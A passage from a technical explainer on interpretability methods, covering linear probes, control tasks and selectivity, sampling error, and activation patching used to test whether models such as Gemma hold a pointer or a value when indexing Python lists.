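where w_d is the row of W_U for that digit and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Dividing all ten scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. So the linear probe whose rows are w_d ∘ g, with no constant term, always picks the digit to which the model gives the highest score.

Gemma answers 97% of the prompts correctly, so a linear probe with at least that accuracy on those prompts exists at the final layer. The final plateau is therefore useful mainly as a check on the fitting procedure. If the trained probe ended at 70%, the likely cause would be too little data or a badly chosen penalty.

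This guarantee doesn't apply to earlier layers. A transformer could answer every prompt correctly even if its target probe stayed at the 33.7% floor until the last attention step, because that step could still fetch the item. The layer at which the probe's accuracy rises is therefore a finding about the model.

A linear probe can also read a digit well before the model's output step could decode it. The logit lens tests for this by applying the final normalisation and W_U to earlier layers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) compares the logit lens with trained linear probes in a 36-layer model that adds numbers. The probes exceeded 80% accuracy from about layer 24, while the lens recovered little until layer 30. Part of such a gap can come from the lens, because the final normalisation doesn't quite suit the vectors of earlier layers. Still, the comparison shows that a probe's accuracy need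 not rise at the same stage as the model puts its answer into the form of an output token.

To compare models, researchers need a rule for when the rise in probe accuracy has happened. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of small transformers that follow a chain of links through a permutation, uses probes that read the position just before the answer. It defines the onset as the first depth at which a probe's accuracy exceeds that of a control probe, fitted to shuffled labels, by at least 0.5. For random digits, such a control should score about 10%. If the model had selected nothing, the difference would then be at most about 0.24, well below the threshold, while Gemma's 85% would give a difference of 0.75 and place the onset at layer 13. A rule that only required accuracy to be significantly above 10% would place the onset at the first layer where any item was readable at the last position.

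## How can what the probe has learned be told apart from what the model has computed?

A probe's accuracy depends on both the model's vectors and the probe's training. With enough labelled examples, the probe may learn to compute the right labels in a way the model doesn't, and its accuracy alone doesn't reveal this. The usual check is to train the same probe on a second set of labels that the model can't have computed, and compare the two accuracies.

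### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised this check for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe reads a word's vector and outputs one of 45 tags, such as noun or adjective. To build the control task, they give each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn according to the tags' real frequencies so that the control labels are about as unevenly spread as the real ones. If "bank" gets the adverb tag, every "bank" in the training and test sentences counts as an adverb, whatever its context.

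Grammar is no help with such labels. The probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise the word's entry in the table, and on words that never occurred in training it can only guess. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks.

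| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe also learns almost the entire random table, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe memorises less, though still a great deal. Limiting its weight matrix to rank 10, so that it uses only ten combinations of the vector's numbers, lowers its accuracy by 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control.

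Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which suggests that the first represents parts of speech slightly better. But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe gains accuracy on the first layer by relying on the identity of the word, which is easier to read from that layer. The same problem could affect any plot of accuracy against depth, so *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) plots selectivity next to accuracy for every layer of models ranging from BERT to Llama 3.1.

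The construction doesn't carry over directly to lists of digits, because it needs something that recurs in training and test data, as words do, and almost every list prompt is unique. If each prompt got its own random digit, any probe, however flexible, would score 10% on held-out prompts. A random table over the target's digit would also fail. If the table is one-to-one, for example turning every 7 into a 2 and every 2 into a 5, it only renames the classes, so the control accuracy equals the real one.

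### Can a vector contain random labels?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, dispute an assumption behind control tasks, that a representation can't encode random labels and so control accuracy measures only the probe. If so, a probe should do equally well on the control task whichever model supplied the vectors. But when they trained probes to predict random word tags from GPT-2 and from a copy with random weights, logistic regression scored 48.75% on the trained model and 35.76% on the random one, and a two-layer network scored 69.58% and 45.71%.

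The two checks can rank methods in opposite orders. Li and colleagues also tried a method without a separate classifier, in which they trained an artificial prefix that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag. It had the lowest selectivity of their three methods, with a difference of only 19.8 points between real and random tags. But by the other check, it learned the least on its own. On the random copy of GPT-2, it reached just 13.14% on the real tags, barely above the 12.58% for always naming the most common tag, while the two classifiers reached 38.84% and 47.89%.

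The results refute the assumption in its strong form, but control tasks don't depend on it. In Hewitt and Liang's construction, the probe has to identify the word from its vector, so the control score depends on how well the vector preserves word identity. The vector can't contain the table of random labels, because the researchers drew it after the model had been trained. Control accuracy therefore measures how much a given probe can memorise from a given representation. Subtracting it is reasonable when interpreting that representation, but the figure isn't a property of the probe that holds for other models, and low selectivity can come from a very informative vector as well as from an overly flexible probe.

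Lists are an extreme case. Suppose a researcher assigns one random digit to each queried index, so that all prompts ending in `nums[4]` are labeled 2 and all those ending in `nums[1]` are labeled 9. Once the index is linearly readable at the last position, a linear probe can learn this six-entry table perfectly. Before the model selects an item, the target probe might score 30% and the control probe 100%, for a selectivity of −70 percentage points. The control would be a good way to find the layer at which the index arrives, but it would be useless as a baseline for the target probe.

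### Shuffling labels among comparable cases

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) adapts control tasks to a confounder like the queried index. It studies chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas took the model's state at each token of such a chain and inserted it into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the state.

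The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. Over 25 tasks, the average was 0.836 for a Llama model and 0.796 for a Qwen model. However, states from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the chain and predicting the typical success rate there.

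To measure this, the researchers trained two kinds of control probe. The origin control gives each position in the chain one random label, shared by all states at that position, like the table of six indices above. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the states at each position. This preserves each position's success rate and removes only the link between the labels and individual questions.

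| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The success rate at each position thus accounts for only a few points above chance, and most of what the probe reads is specific to the state. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but in the weakest case the probe may be no better than chance. It scored 0.524, with a spread of 0.053 between folds. Its selectivity of 0.042 overstates its lead over chance, because the control happened to score below chance, at 0.482. A difference between two scores should always be reported with both scores.

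For lists, the queried index replaces the position in the chain. The researcher gives each prompt the label of another prompt with the same index and retrains the probe. This preserves how often each digit is the answer for each index but breaks the link between the label and the list. With uniformly random digits, accuracy should drop to about 10%. If it is clearly higher, there is an error, such as a digit that is far too common at one index or test prompts that also occur in the training set. The control is more informative for lists of words or lists from real code, where some items may be much more common at the start than at the end.

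But the shuffle also removes the advantage a target probe gets from simply predicting the most common digit in each list. Such a probe reaches 33.7%, as calculated above, and would show a selectivity of almost 24 points even if the model had not selected any item. A control for lists should preserve that advantage.

### Probing for an item that the prompt didn't request

One way to tell what the probe has learned from what the model has computed, which nobody appears to have tried, would be to train the same probe on the same vectors to output an item that the prompt doesn't ask for, such as the one after the target. For `nums = [2,8,1,9,7,4]` followed by `nums[4]`, the label would be 4 instead of 7. When the prompt asks for the last item, the label would be the first item.

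If the model has selected nothing, this task is exactly as hard as the target task. Each place supplies the next item in as many prompts as it supplies the target, so a place that is especially easy to read helps both probes equally. The wrapping matters here. Without it, the first item would never be a control label, and in Gemma the first item is by far the most readable. Any ANDs of index and item that the MLPs produce as by-products should also help both probes about equally, unless training has favoured the matching pairs, and in that case the model has begun to select. The quantity of interest is

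S(ℓ) = target accuracy at layer ℓ − next-item accuracy at layer ℓ

Under the assumptions used for the earlier baselines, the expected values are as follows.

| Readable at the last position | Target | Next item | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list and index, nothing selected | 33.7% | 33.7% | 0 |
| Selected target and the whole list | 100% | 35.8% | 64 |
| Selected target only | 100% | 10.0% | 90 |

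The 35.8% in the middle row is the accuracy of a probe that can identify the target, sets aside one copy of it and picks the most common of the five remaining digits. The last two rows show that S can grow by 26 points just because the distractors become harder to read, so the plot should show both accuracies. The next-item curve is also useful on its own because it measures how readable an unrequested item is, without the mix of targets and distractors that complicates the per-index curves.

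For Gemma, this control would show what the target probe's 30% score before layer 13 means. If the next-item probe also scores around 30% there, the model has probably not selected an item yet. If it scores 15%, the model already favours the requested item. The control would also help interpret a target probe score that rose slowly to 45% or 50%, a result that the fixed baselines leave ambiguous.

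A researcher could extend the comparison to all five unrequested items, which are one to five places after the target. If attention spreads over adjacent items, the probes for the immediate neighbours should do better than the probe for the item three places away. That would indicate imprecise selection, and comparing the target with only one neighbour would underestimate how well the target stands out from the rest of the list. The extra probes need little additional computation because they use activations the researcher has already recorded. The researcher should tune the penalty separately for each probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted their controls with the penalty chosen for the real probe, which may put a control at a slight disadvantage and so inflate the difference between the two.

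### More dimensions than prompts

The Gemma experiment had at most 600 prompts for training, and each vector has 2,560 numbers. For each digit the probe has 2,561 adjustable numbers, counting the constant. To fit n training prompts exactly, it has to solve n equations of the form

w · hⱼ + b = yⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 if prompt j has that digit as its label and 0 otherwise. With 480 equations and 2,561 unknowns there is always a solution, provided that the vectors are in general position, meaning that none is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed). The probe can then reach 100% on its training prompts for any labels at all, including shuffled ones.

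The proviso may not hold in some layers. If the vectors followed the additive formula for place and digit exactly, they would vary in only 59 independent directions, nine for each of the six places and five for the index, and a probe could not fit arbitrary labels to 480 of them. Real vectors probably fall between this case and one where the probe can fit any labels, because each layer's nonlinear steps add further variation. Training accuracy on shuffled labels is worth reporting because it shows how much freedom the probe has at each layer, though it gives no information about the target.

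When many solutions fit the training data, the penalty on large weights determines which one training selects, and the solutions give different predictions on new prompts. Held-out accuracy therefore depends on the vectors, the number of prompts and the penalty. On average it can't exceed the accuracy of the best possible linear probe, and with 480 prompts it may be well below it. For Gemma's middle items, where the measured accuracy is 35–60%, the best linear probe could be much more accurate.

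A probe trained on few examples may therefore detect selection later than it happens. Suppose the target's digit is already present at the last position in layer 11, but as a small component among much larger ones. A probe with 480 examples might miss it there and find it only at layer 13, where the component is larger. The sharp rise would then reflect the amplification of a component that was already present. It is safe to say that selection happens "by layer 13", since more data could move the onset earlier but would be unlikely to move it later.

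The remedy is to train the same probe on 500, 2,000 and 8,000 prompts and see whether held-out accuracy still improves. Prompts are easy to generate. Hewitt and Liang found that a smaller training set made nonlinear part-of-speech probes more selective, because memorising a random table takes more examples than learning a rule. This argument for small samples doesn't apply to list indexing, which has no comparable table to memorise.

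Researchers can choose the penalty by nested cross-validation. They set aside part of each training set, compare penalties on it, refit with the best one and only then look at the test prompts. Mehrafarin and Konstas used this method to choose among eight values from 0.0001 to 1,000. They also give the conversion to scikit-learn's setting, C = 1/(αn), where α is the penalty relative to the average loss and n is the number of training examples. At the default C of 1, α is about 0.002 for 480 prompts and about 0.0001 for 8,000. Keeping C fixed along a learning curve therefore weakens the penalty as the training set grows, which may explain part of the change in accuracy.

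Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, had a similar shortage of data. They predicted ratings of words, such as how concrete or pleasant people find them, from vectors with up to 5,376 numbers. They trained each probe on 3,200 words, with strong penalties between 1,000 and 10,000. They measured R² on held-out words, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. On shuffled ratings, R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Since selectivity subtracts this number, a probe with an R² of 0.30 on real ratings and −0.50 on shuffled ones would have a selectivity of 0.80, mostly because the control probe overfitted so badly. Accuracy on digits is less prone to this, because a probe trained on shuffled digits rarely falls far below 10%.

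### How large is the sampling error?

If a probe has true accuracy p, its measured accuracy on n independent test prompts has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For an accuracy of 85% and 120 prompts, this is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 120) = 0.033, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or 6.4 points. If the target probe and the next-item probe both have true accuracy of 30% and their errors are unrelated, the variances add, and the margin for the difference S is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.21 / 120), or 11.6 points.

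| Measured quantity | 120 test prompts | 600 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy near 30% | ±8.2 | ±3.7 | ±1.2 |
| Accuracy near 50% | ±8.9 | ±4.0 | ±1.3 |
| Accuracy near 85% | ±6.4 | ±2.9 | ±0.9 |
| S, both accuracies near 30% | ±11.6 | ±5.2 | ±1.6 |

By the same method, the 55-point jump at layer 13 has a margin of error of only about ten points with 120 test prompts. Weak selection in the layers before the jump would take more prompts to detect. An S of 8 points there would be indistinguishable from zero with 120 prompts but clear with 600.

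These margins cover only the choice of test prompts. A different set of training prompts would give a different probe, and repeating the whole procedure with newly generated prompts is the best way to include that variation. Barez and colleagues list stability across seeds and data splits among their six standards for probing studies. For logistic regression, the variation comes from the data, and the solver's random seed hardly matters because the loss is convex. Tikhomirova and Wulff drew ten random subsets of words and split each into five folds, which gave 50 estimates for every combination of model, layer and property.

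A probe can have stable accuracy without having found a stable direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights of probes trained on different folds and took the least similar pair for each task and layer. The median cosine similarity of these pairs was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen. When they compared the difference between the average recovering state and the average failed state instead, the median was 0.99. Researchers who want to intervene on the target's direction may therefore do better to start from differences between averages than from the probe's weights.

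### Does the target have one code for all places?

A probe can reach high target accuracy with either of two representations. The model may copy the requested digit into a shared code, in which "the answer is 7" has the same direction whether the 7 came from index 1 or index 4. Or it may keep a separate code for each index and enlarge the component for the requested one, so that "index 4 is 7" is stronger than the other five components. A linear probe can easily decode the requested digit in the second case too, because it sums the evidence for each digit over all six indices, and the enlarged component gives the requested digit the highest total.

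To separate the two, a researcher can train the target probe on prompts that ask for five of the places and test it on prompts that ask for the sixth. Accuracy should barely drop if the places share a common code. If each place has a separate code, the probe should score close to 10%, because it was never trained on an example in which the item at the sixth place was the answer and so has learned to ignore that item. If the codes overlap, accuracy will be somewhere in between. Repeating the test with each place left out in turn gives a held-out prediction for all 600 prompts.

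Gemma must use a common code for the digits near the end of the model, because its output step uses the same ten rows of weights for them whatever the index. It is still unknown whether accuracy on the omitted place rises at layer 13, together with ordinary target accuracy, or some layers later. A delay would mean that the model first strengthens the item in its place-specific form and only then converts it to the common code.

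Mehrafarin and Konstas ran a comparable test by training a probe on one reasoning task and scoring it on another. For both models, 587 of the 600 ordered pairs of tasks scored above chance, but the average AUROC was only 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen, compared with 0.836 and 0.796 within the same task. Control probes with shuffled labels scored 0.518 and 0.507 on transfer. Recovering states therefore share something across tasks, but much of what the probe detects is specific to one task. Probes for places in a list could well transfer only partly too.

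### Unseen lists and untrained models

Test prompts should contain lists that were not in the probe's training data. This is nearly automatic in the Gemma dataset, since 600 random draws from a million lists contain on average only 0.18 pairs of identical lists. But a researcher may want to use each list six times, once for every index, so that the prompts differ only in the query. A random split would then put the same list into both training and test data. With 100 lists and 2,560 dimensions, a per-index probe could learn to recognise the individual lists and recall their digits. The split has to keep all six prompts of a list together, as Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all states from one question in the same fold.

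Running the probes on a model with random weights shows how much the architecture provides without any learning. The probes may still do surprisingly well. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Only selectivity clearly distinguished the two, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. An untrained transformer tends to spread its attention fairly evenly, so the last position may receive a rough mixture of all the tokens in the prompt. That mixture contains approximate counts of the digits, which are enough for a probe to guess the most common one. Target accuracy of up to about a third would therefore be unremarkable in a random model, while 85% would point to a fault in the experiment.

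But a low score on the random model doesn't rule out by-products in the trained one. Li and colleagues found with their random tags that a trained model can make even arbitrary labels easier to read. The next-item probe is the more direct comparison because it uses the trained model's own vectors.

### Choosing a layer

Reporting the layer with the highest accuracy introduces a bias, because the maximum of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose a per-index probe had a true accuracy of 50% at all 35 points in the Gemma plot. With 120 test prompts and independent errors, the best of the 35 measurements would average almost 60%. The actual bias would be smaller but not zero, because adjacent layers have similar vectors and are tested on the same prompts.

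Picking the layer on one set of prompts and reporting its accuracy on another avoids this. Li and Subramani divide their data into 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test, and a layer can be chosen on the 10% portion like any other setting. Mehrafarin and Konstas report the middle of three late layers and also give the results for the other two. For each model, the reported layer is within 0.003 AUROC of the best of the three, although the earliest of Llama's three layers is 0.017 below the reported one.

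The best layer also depends on the measure. In the encoder models that Tikhomirova and Wulff studied, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 29.7% of cases by raw R², but in 7.4% by selectivity.

The Gemma experiment plots every layer, which avoids the bias of reporting only the maximum, but the onset is also a selected layer. If the onset is defined as the first layer above some threshold, each earlier layer has a chance to cross it by luck, so noise tends to make the onset look too early. This hardly matters when the curve rises from 30% to 85% in a single step, but in a model whose curve climbs by four or five points per layer, the onset measured on 120 test prompts could easily be off by several layers.

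## Does a rise in target accuracy mark the choosing of the item or the copying of its value?

A target probe is trained to output digits, so it can detect a choice only once the chosen digit has reached the last position. Suppose that at layer 10 the vector there holds a pointer to the fifth item and nothing else about the answer. The model has in effect chosen the item, and later layers will fetch its value, which is 7 in `nums = [2,8,1,9,7,4]`. But the pointer is the same for every list, so the probe can't use it to predict the digit, and the probe's accuracy stays at or below the 33.7% floor for a model that has selected nothing.

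If the last position fetches the digit directly from the list, the index must arrive there in an earlier layer than the digit, though the gap could be one layer or fifteen. Where an attention head reads from depends on the vector at its own position before that layer's attention adds anything. The closing line break is the same in every prompt, and the list items come before the query, so neither contains information about the index. In the layer that first brings the index to the last position, no head there can yet favour the fifth item. This order need not hold if the model fetches the digit at an earlier token, such as the closing bracket, and then copies it to the end.

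A second probe, trained to output the index, wouldn't settle the matter, because it would score 100% as soon as the index was linearly readable, whether or not the model was using it. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang et al., 2026) reports a large gap between readability and use in a 36-layer Qwen model asked to name a country's continent. For each pair of countries, the researchers computed a direction that separates questions about one from questions about the other. The direction identified the right country for every test question at every layer, but removing it hurt the answer more than random changes of the same size only from layer 28 on. The model recalls continents from its training, so the layer numbers don't carry over to lists, but a pointer to a list item could also be readable long before it affects the output. To find out when it starts to do so, researchers have to change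 the model's internal state and watch the output.

### Moving the question without the answer

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, did this with 18 models, from GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) to Llama 2 (70 billion). Their 15 retrieval tasks include answering questions about short stories and finding the variable of a given type in a Python snippet. Each prompt has a context C and a request R, and R(C) is the correct answer. List indexing isn't among the tasks, but it fits the scheme, with the list as the context and the index as the request.

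The intervention uses two prompts. The researchers run the first and record the residual stream at its last position after a given layer. They then run the second and overwrite its last position with that vector at the same layer. All earlier positions keep their own vectors, so the remaining layers work with the last-position vector from the first prompt and the story from the second. The researchers call this request-patching when it has the effect described below. For Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the outcome depended on the layer as follows.

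| Layer of the patch | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | R₂(C₂) | The second prompt's own answer, as if nothing had happened |
| 15 to 16 | R₁(C₂) | The first prompt's question, answered from the second prompt's story |
| After 27 | R₁(C₁) | The first prompt's answer |

If the first prompt asks for the city and the second for the main character's name, a patch from the first into the second at layer 16 makes the model name the city in the second story. So by that layer the last position holds the question in a form that later layers can apply to any story. The position doesn't mainly hold the answer until about ten layers later. A target probe's accuracy at layer 16 might therefore still be near its floor, even though the model has already determined what to look for.

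It might also be well above the floor, because the first prompt's answer could already be present in the vector but too weak to outweigh what later layers fetch from the second story. Patching tests what controls the output, so it can miss an answer that a probe can read.

The change at layer 15 is as abrupt as the rise in Gemma's target curve. Between layers 14 and 15, the rate at which the model answered the transplanted question rose from chance to the model's normal accuracy. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model works out the question at earlier tokens over several layers, and that the jump occurs when the result reaches the last position. An abrupt rise in the curve for one position therefore doesn't show that the underlying computation was abrupt.

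The researchers tested all 106 pairs of model and task in which the model was at least 70% accurate. In 98 of them, a patch at the best layer gave R₁(C₂) at least 70% of the probability that the model normally assigns to the right answer. Choosing the best layer inflates the result a little, but chance can't explain an effect of this size. The effect also appeared when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the vector seems to represent what the question asks for and not just its place in the text.

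The main exception is a task in which the prompt contains pairs of random strings and the model has to repeat the string that followed a given one. Large models showed no clear stage at which they had the request but not the answer. Variengien and Winsor suggest that both steps are so simple that a large model performs them several times in parallel, in overlapping layers. Reading a 4 out of `nums[4]` is about as simple, so in a large model the pointer stage for list indexing may be short or indistinct.

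They also examined what the later layers of Pythia-2.8b do with a transplanted question. The attention heads behaved much as they do when the prompt really contains that question, which suggests that the patch triggers the model's ordinary retrieval. But when the researchers changed only where the heads attend, the right answer got a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.69 after a full patch. Retrieval therefore involves more than attending to the right word, and the MLPs in late layers seem to contribute much of the rest. For a value probe, this means that retrieval may not be complete when attention first brings in the item.

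### Do newer models also hold a pointer first?

Zhou ran a similar test on three newer models, with four facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" in each prompt. He replaced the model's state at the end of a question with the state from another prompt, whose question was about a fact in a different place. The Qwen model then answered with the fact at that place in its own prompt in 80.9% of cases, the Gemma model in 72.0% and the Llama model in 51.3%. When the two questions were about the same place, the models gave those answers in only 1.7%, 13.9% and 6.1% of cases. They rarely gave the other prompt's answer, so the state mostly carried the fact's place, not its content.

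His explanation has a simple form. In the middle layers, the state at the end of question q in context C is approximately

h(C, q) = c_C + a_p

where c_C depends only on the context and a_p only on the place p of the fact that the question is about. If this is right, adding a₂ − a₁ to the state should redirect any question about the first fact to the second. Zhou estimated such differences from one set of names and foods and added them to prompts with another set. The model named the intended food in 84.1% of cases for Qwen, 53.9% for Gemma and 36.2% for Llama, while random vectors of the same length almost never worked. The additive formula is therefore a good approximation for Qwen and a rough one for the other two.

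The vectors were computed from the question and the facts together. Vectors computed from the question alone never selected the intended fact, because "What does Bob eat?" doesn't specify where Bob appears. In list indexing, however, the 4 in `nums[4]` specifies the item's position, so the model could form the pointer without using the list, and possibly at an earlier layer.

Zhou used the chat version of the Gemma model from the list experiment and intervened after layer 22 of 34. At that depth, the hidden state still mainly encoded a position. The list probe, however, could read the requested digit from layer 13. Either Gemma finishes indexing a list at a much earlier layer than it resolves questions about stated facts, or the digit is readable at layer 13 but doesn't yet control the output. The published accuracies can't distinguish these explanations.

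### Three kinds of pointer

A pointer can identify an item by something other than its position. In the example of what Tim loves, Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish a positional pointer (to the fourth group), a lexical pointer (to "Tim") and a reflexive pointer (to the answer word "tea" itself).

The reflexive route is needed because a token can't attend to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" therefore can't contain anything about "tea". If the prompt asks who loves tea, a search for a name marked with "tea" would find nothing, so the model first gets a pointer to "Tim" from a later token and then uses it to find the name. Consistent with this, the reflexive route mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical route mattered most when it came last.

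Their patching test pairs the original prompt about Tim (Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea) with a rearranged one in which Ann stands second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. After the transplant, the output shows which information was in control:

| Information that controls the answer | Output in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other prompt | tea |
| Positional pointer ("the second group") | jam |
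| Lexical pointer ("Ann") | ale |
| Reflexive pointer (to "pie") | pie |

In gemma-2-2b-it, a chat model with two billion parameters, the last position held these pointers at layers 16 to 18. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, the positional pointer accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers matched none of the three routes but clustered around the place it indicated. The pointer to a middle place therefore seems to be present but imprecise.

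A formula that adds up the three influences reproduces the model's behaviour well. The score for the item in group i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups indicated by the three pointers. N is a bell curve centred on the positional pointer's group, with a width σ that depends on the place, and the brackets are 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. The two weights in front of the brackets also vary with the place. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to the results of patching and compared its predicted probabilities with the model's on held-out combinations.

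The agreement was 95%, measured as the similarity between probability distributions, not the share of answers predicted correctly. On this measure, a formula that gives every group the same probability reaches about 50%, and a formula with only a sharp positional pointer reached 44%. Replacing the bell curve with a single sharp peak, but keeping the other two pointers, lowered the agreement to 85%, so the blur makes the formula more accurate.

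For `nums[4]`, the positional pointer is the obvious candidate, because no item in the list is paired with the 4. The blur should also be mild with only six items. But Gemma 3 may be less likely than other models to use a positional pointer. *Shifting Mechanisms* applied the same test to 22 models and compared those that encode word order the same way in every layer with those that vary the encoding between layers, as Gemma 3 does. The lexical or the reflexive route was the most common in all nine models of the second type, including Gemma 3 4B. However, the tasks all involved linked items, where those routes are available. Gemma's 97% accuracy on the Python lists shows that it can retrieve by position when it has few other cues.

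### Telling a pointer from the answer it leads to

The researchers point out that if the patched model outputs "pie" in the design with Ann and Tim, the transplanted state may have held either a reflexive pointer to "pie" or "pie" itself as the finished answer. This ambiguity also applies to a target probe, since a classifier could identify the word from a pointer specific to it.

To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the original prompt. Patching an activation from the second prompt into the original should make the model output "cod" if the activation already holds the answer, but not if it holds only a pointer, which would have nothing to point to. The model did not output "cod" when they patched at the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched one layer later.

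The second result also rules out the explanation that the model suppresses words missing from the prompt. If it did, "cod" should have failed at both layers. The researchers also prevented the last position from attending to the answer word in the original prompt. This blocked the answer at the earlier layer but not at the later one, as expected if the model looks up the word between the two layers.

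The researchers defined the earlier layer as the last one at which patching doesn't copy the finished answer, so the failure to copy it there is partly a matter of definition. But the definition doesn't explain why the share of patched runs that gave the other prompt's answer went from chance level or below to a majority in a single layer. In these models, the value arrives at a fairly definite depth, and a target probe's accuracy would probably rise there. The pointer was in place up to three layers earlier in gemma-2-2b-it and about ten layers earlier in Pythia-2.8b.

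### A patching test for list indexing

The same intervention would work for Python lists, although nobody appears to have published it. The first prompt could be `nums = [2,8,1,9,7,4]` with `nums[4]`, and the second `nums = [3,0,5,6,1,8]` with `nums[1]`. The experimenter would copy the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the last position of the second, one layer at a time. An output of 0, the second prompt's own answer, would mean that the copied state carried over nothing decisive. An output of 1, the fifth item of the second list, would mean that the state holds a pointer to the fifth item. An output of 7, the first prompt's answer, would mean that the state holds the value.

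This pair has a flaw, because 1 is also the index in the second prompt. A model that the patch had merely confused might repeat that digit, and it would look like a pointer. Swapping the 6 and the 1 in the second list removes the problem:

| Carried over from the first prompt | Output with `[3,0,5,6,1,8]` | Output with `[3,0,5,1,6,8]` |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0 | 0 |
| A pointer to the fifth item | 1 | 6 |
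| The value | 7 | 7 |

A pair of prompts is suitable if the two indices differ, the first answer does not occur in the second list, and the second list has different digits at the two indices. About 39% of random pairs from the Gemma dataset meet these conditions, or roughly 140,000 pairs among the 600 prompts. Testing 400 pairs at each of 34 layers takes 13,600 runs on 24-token prompts.

Both ends of the curve are known in advance. Before the first layer, the last position holds the same line break in both prompts, so the patch changes nothing and the output is 0. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the transplanted vector alone, so the output is 7. The finding is how the output changes between these ends, and it is most informative when compared with the target probe's accuracy at the same layer. With the corrected list, the combinations of output and probe accuracy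 would mean the following.

| Target probe | Patched output | Likely state of the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Near its floor | 0 | Nothing yet that decides the answer |
| Near its floor | 6 | A pointer, with the value still to come |
| High | 6 | The value is readable, but the pointer still decides |
| High | 7 | The value is there and decides |
| Near its floor | 7 | The first list and the index are there, not yet combined |

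If Gemma's jump at layer 13 marks the arrival of the value the model later uses, the output should change from 0 to 6 before layer 13 and to 7 at layer 13. If the output is still 6 at layer 20, the probe has found an early copy of the digit, and later layers fetch the item from the list again. Zhou's result at layer 22 makes this a serious possibility. Variengien and Winsor's work does too, because the pointer in their story questions was in control from roughly 40% to 80% of the way through the models, and layer 13 is at the beginning of that range. But the pointer stage came earlier in their random-string task, which is closer to list indexing in its simplicity.

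The last row of the table describes a different order, in which the values arrive first and the model then chooses among them at the last position. Gemma may work this way, since its per-index probes could read several items there before layer 13. Wei and colleagues found evidence for such a choice in a Qwen base model that was asked for the capital of one of two countries. They edited its state at layer 26 so that it turned to the other country. They then ran two continuations from the edited state and, at a later layer, steered one towards the first country and the other towards the second. In most cases, this steering could still make either capital the favoured answer, so both must have been available. None of the three chat models they studied passed the full test, so this may be a peculiarity of one model and task.

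Testing for reflexive pointers requires an additional set of pairs. If the state points to the digit 7 by its value rather than to the fifth place, the pointer fails when the second list has no 7, and the output may be scattered. The researcher can repeat the test with second lists that contain a 7 somewhere other than at the two indices. If the output is 7 with these lists but not with the others at the same layer, the state holds a pointer to the digit and not yet the digit itself.

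The prompts also don't separate an item's order in the list from its distance from the end. In all of them, the fifth item is the fourteenth token and is ten tokens before the end, so a pointer to "the fifth item" and a pointer to "ten tokens back" lead to the same token. Adding a line of code between the list and the query in the second prompt would separate the two, because it would change the item's distance from the end but not its order in the list.

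The output could also go straight from 0 to 7. If the model retrieves the item at the index or the closing bracket, the last position receives the finished digit and never holds a pointer. The rise in the target probe's accuracy would then mark the second copying of the value, some layers after the model chose the item and retrieved its value at the earlier position. Patching only the last position couldn't show where that retrieval happened.

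### When the next token is not the selected item

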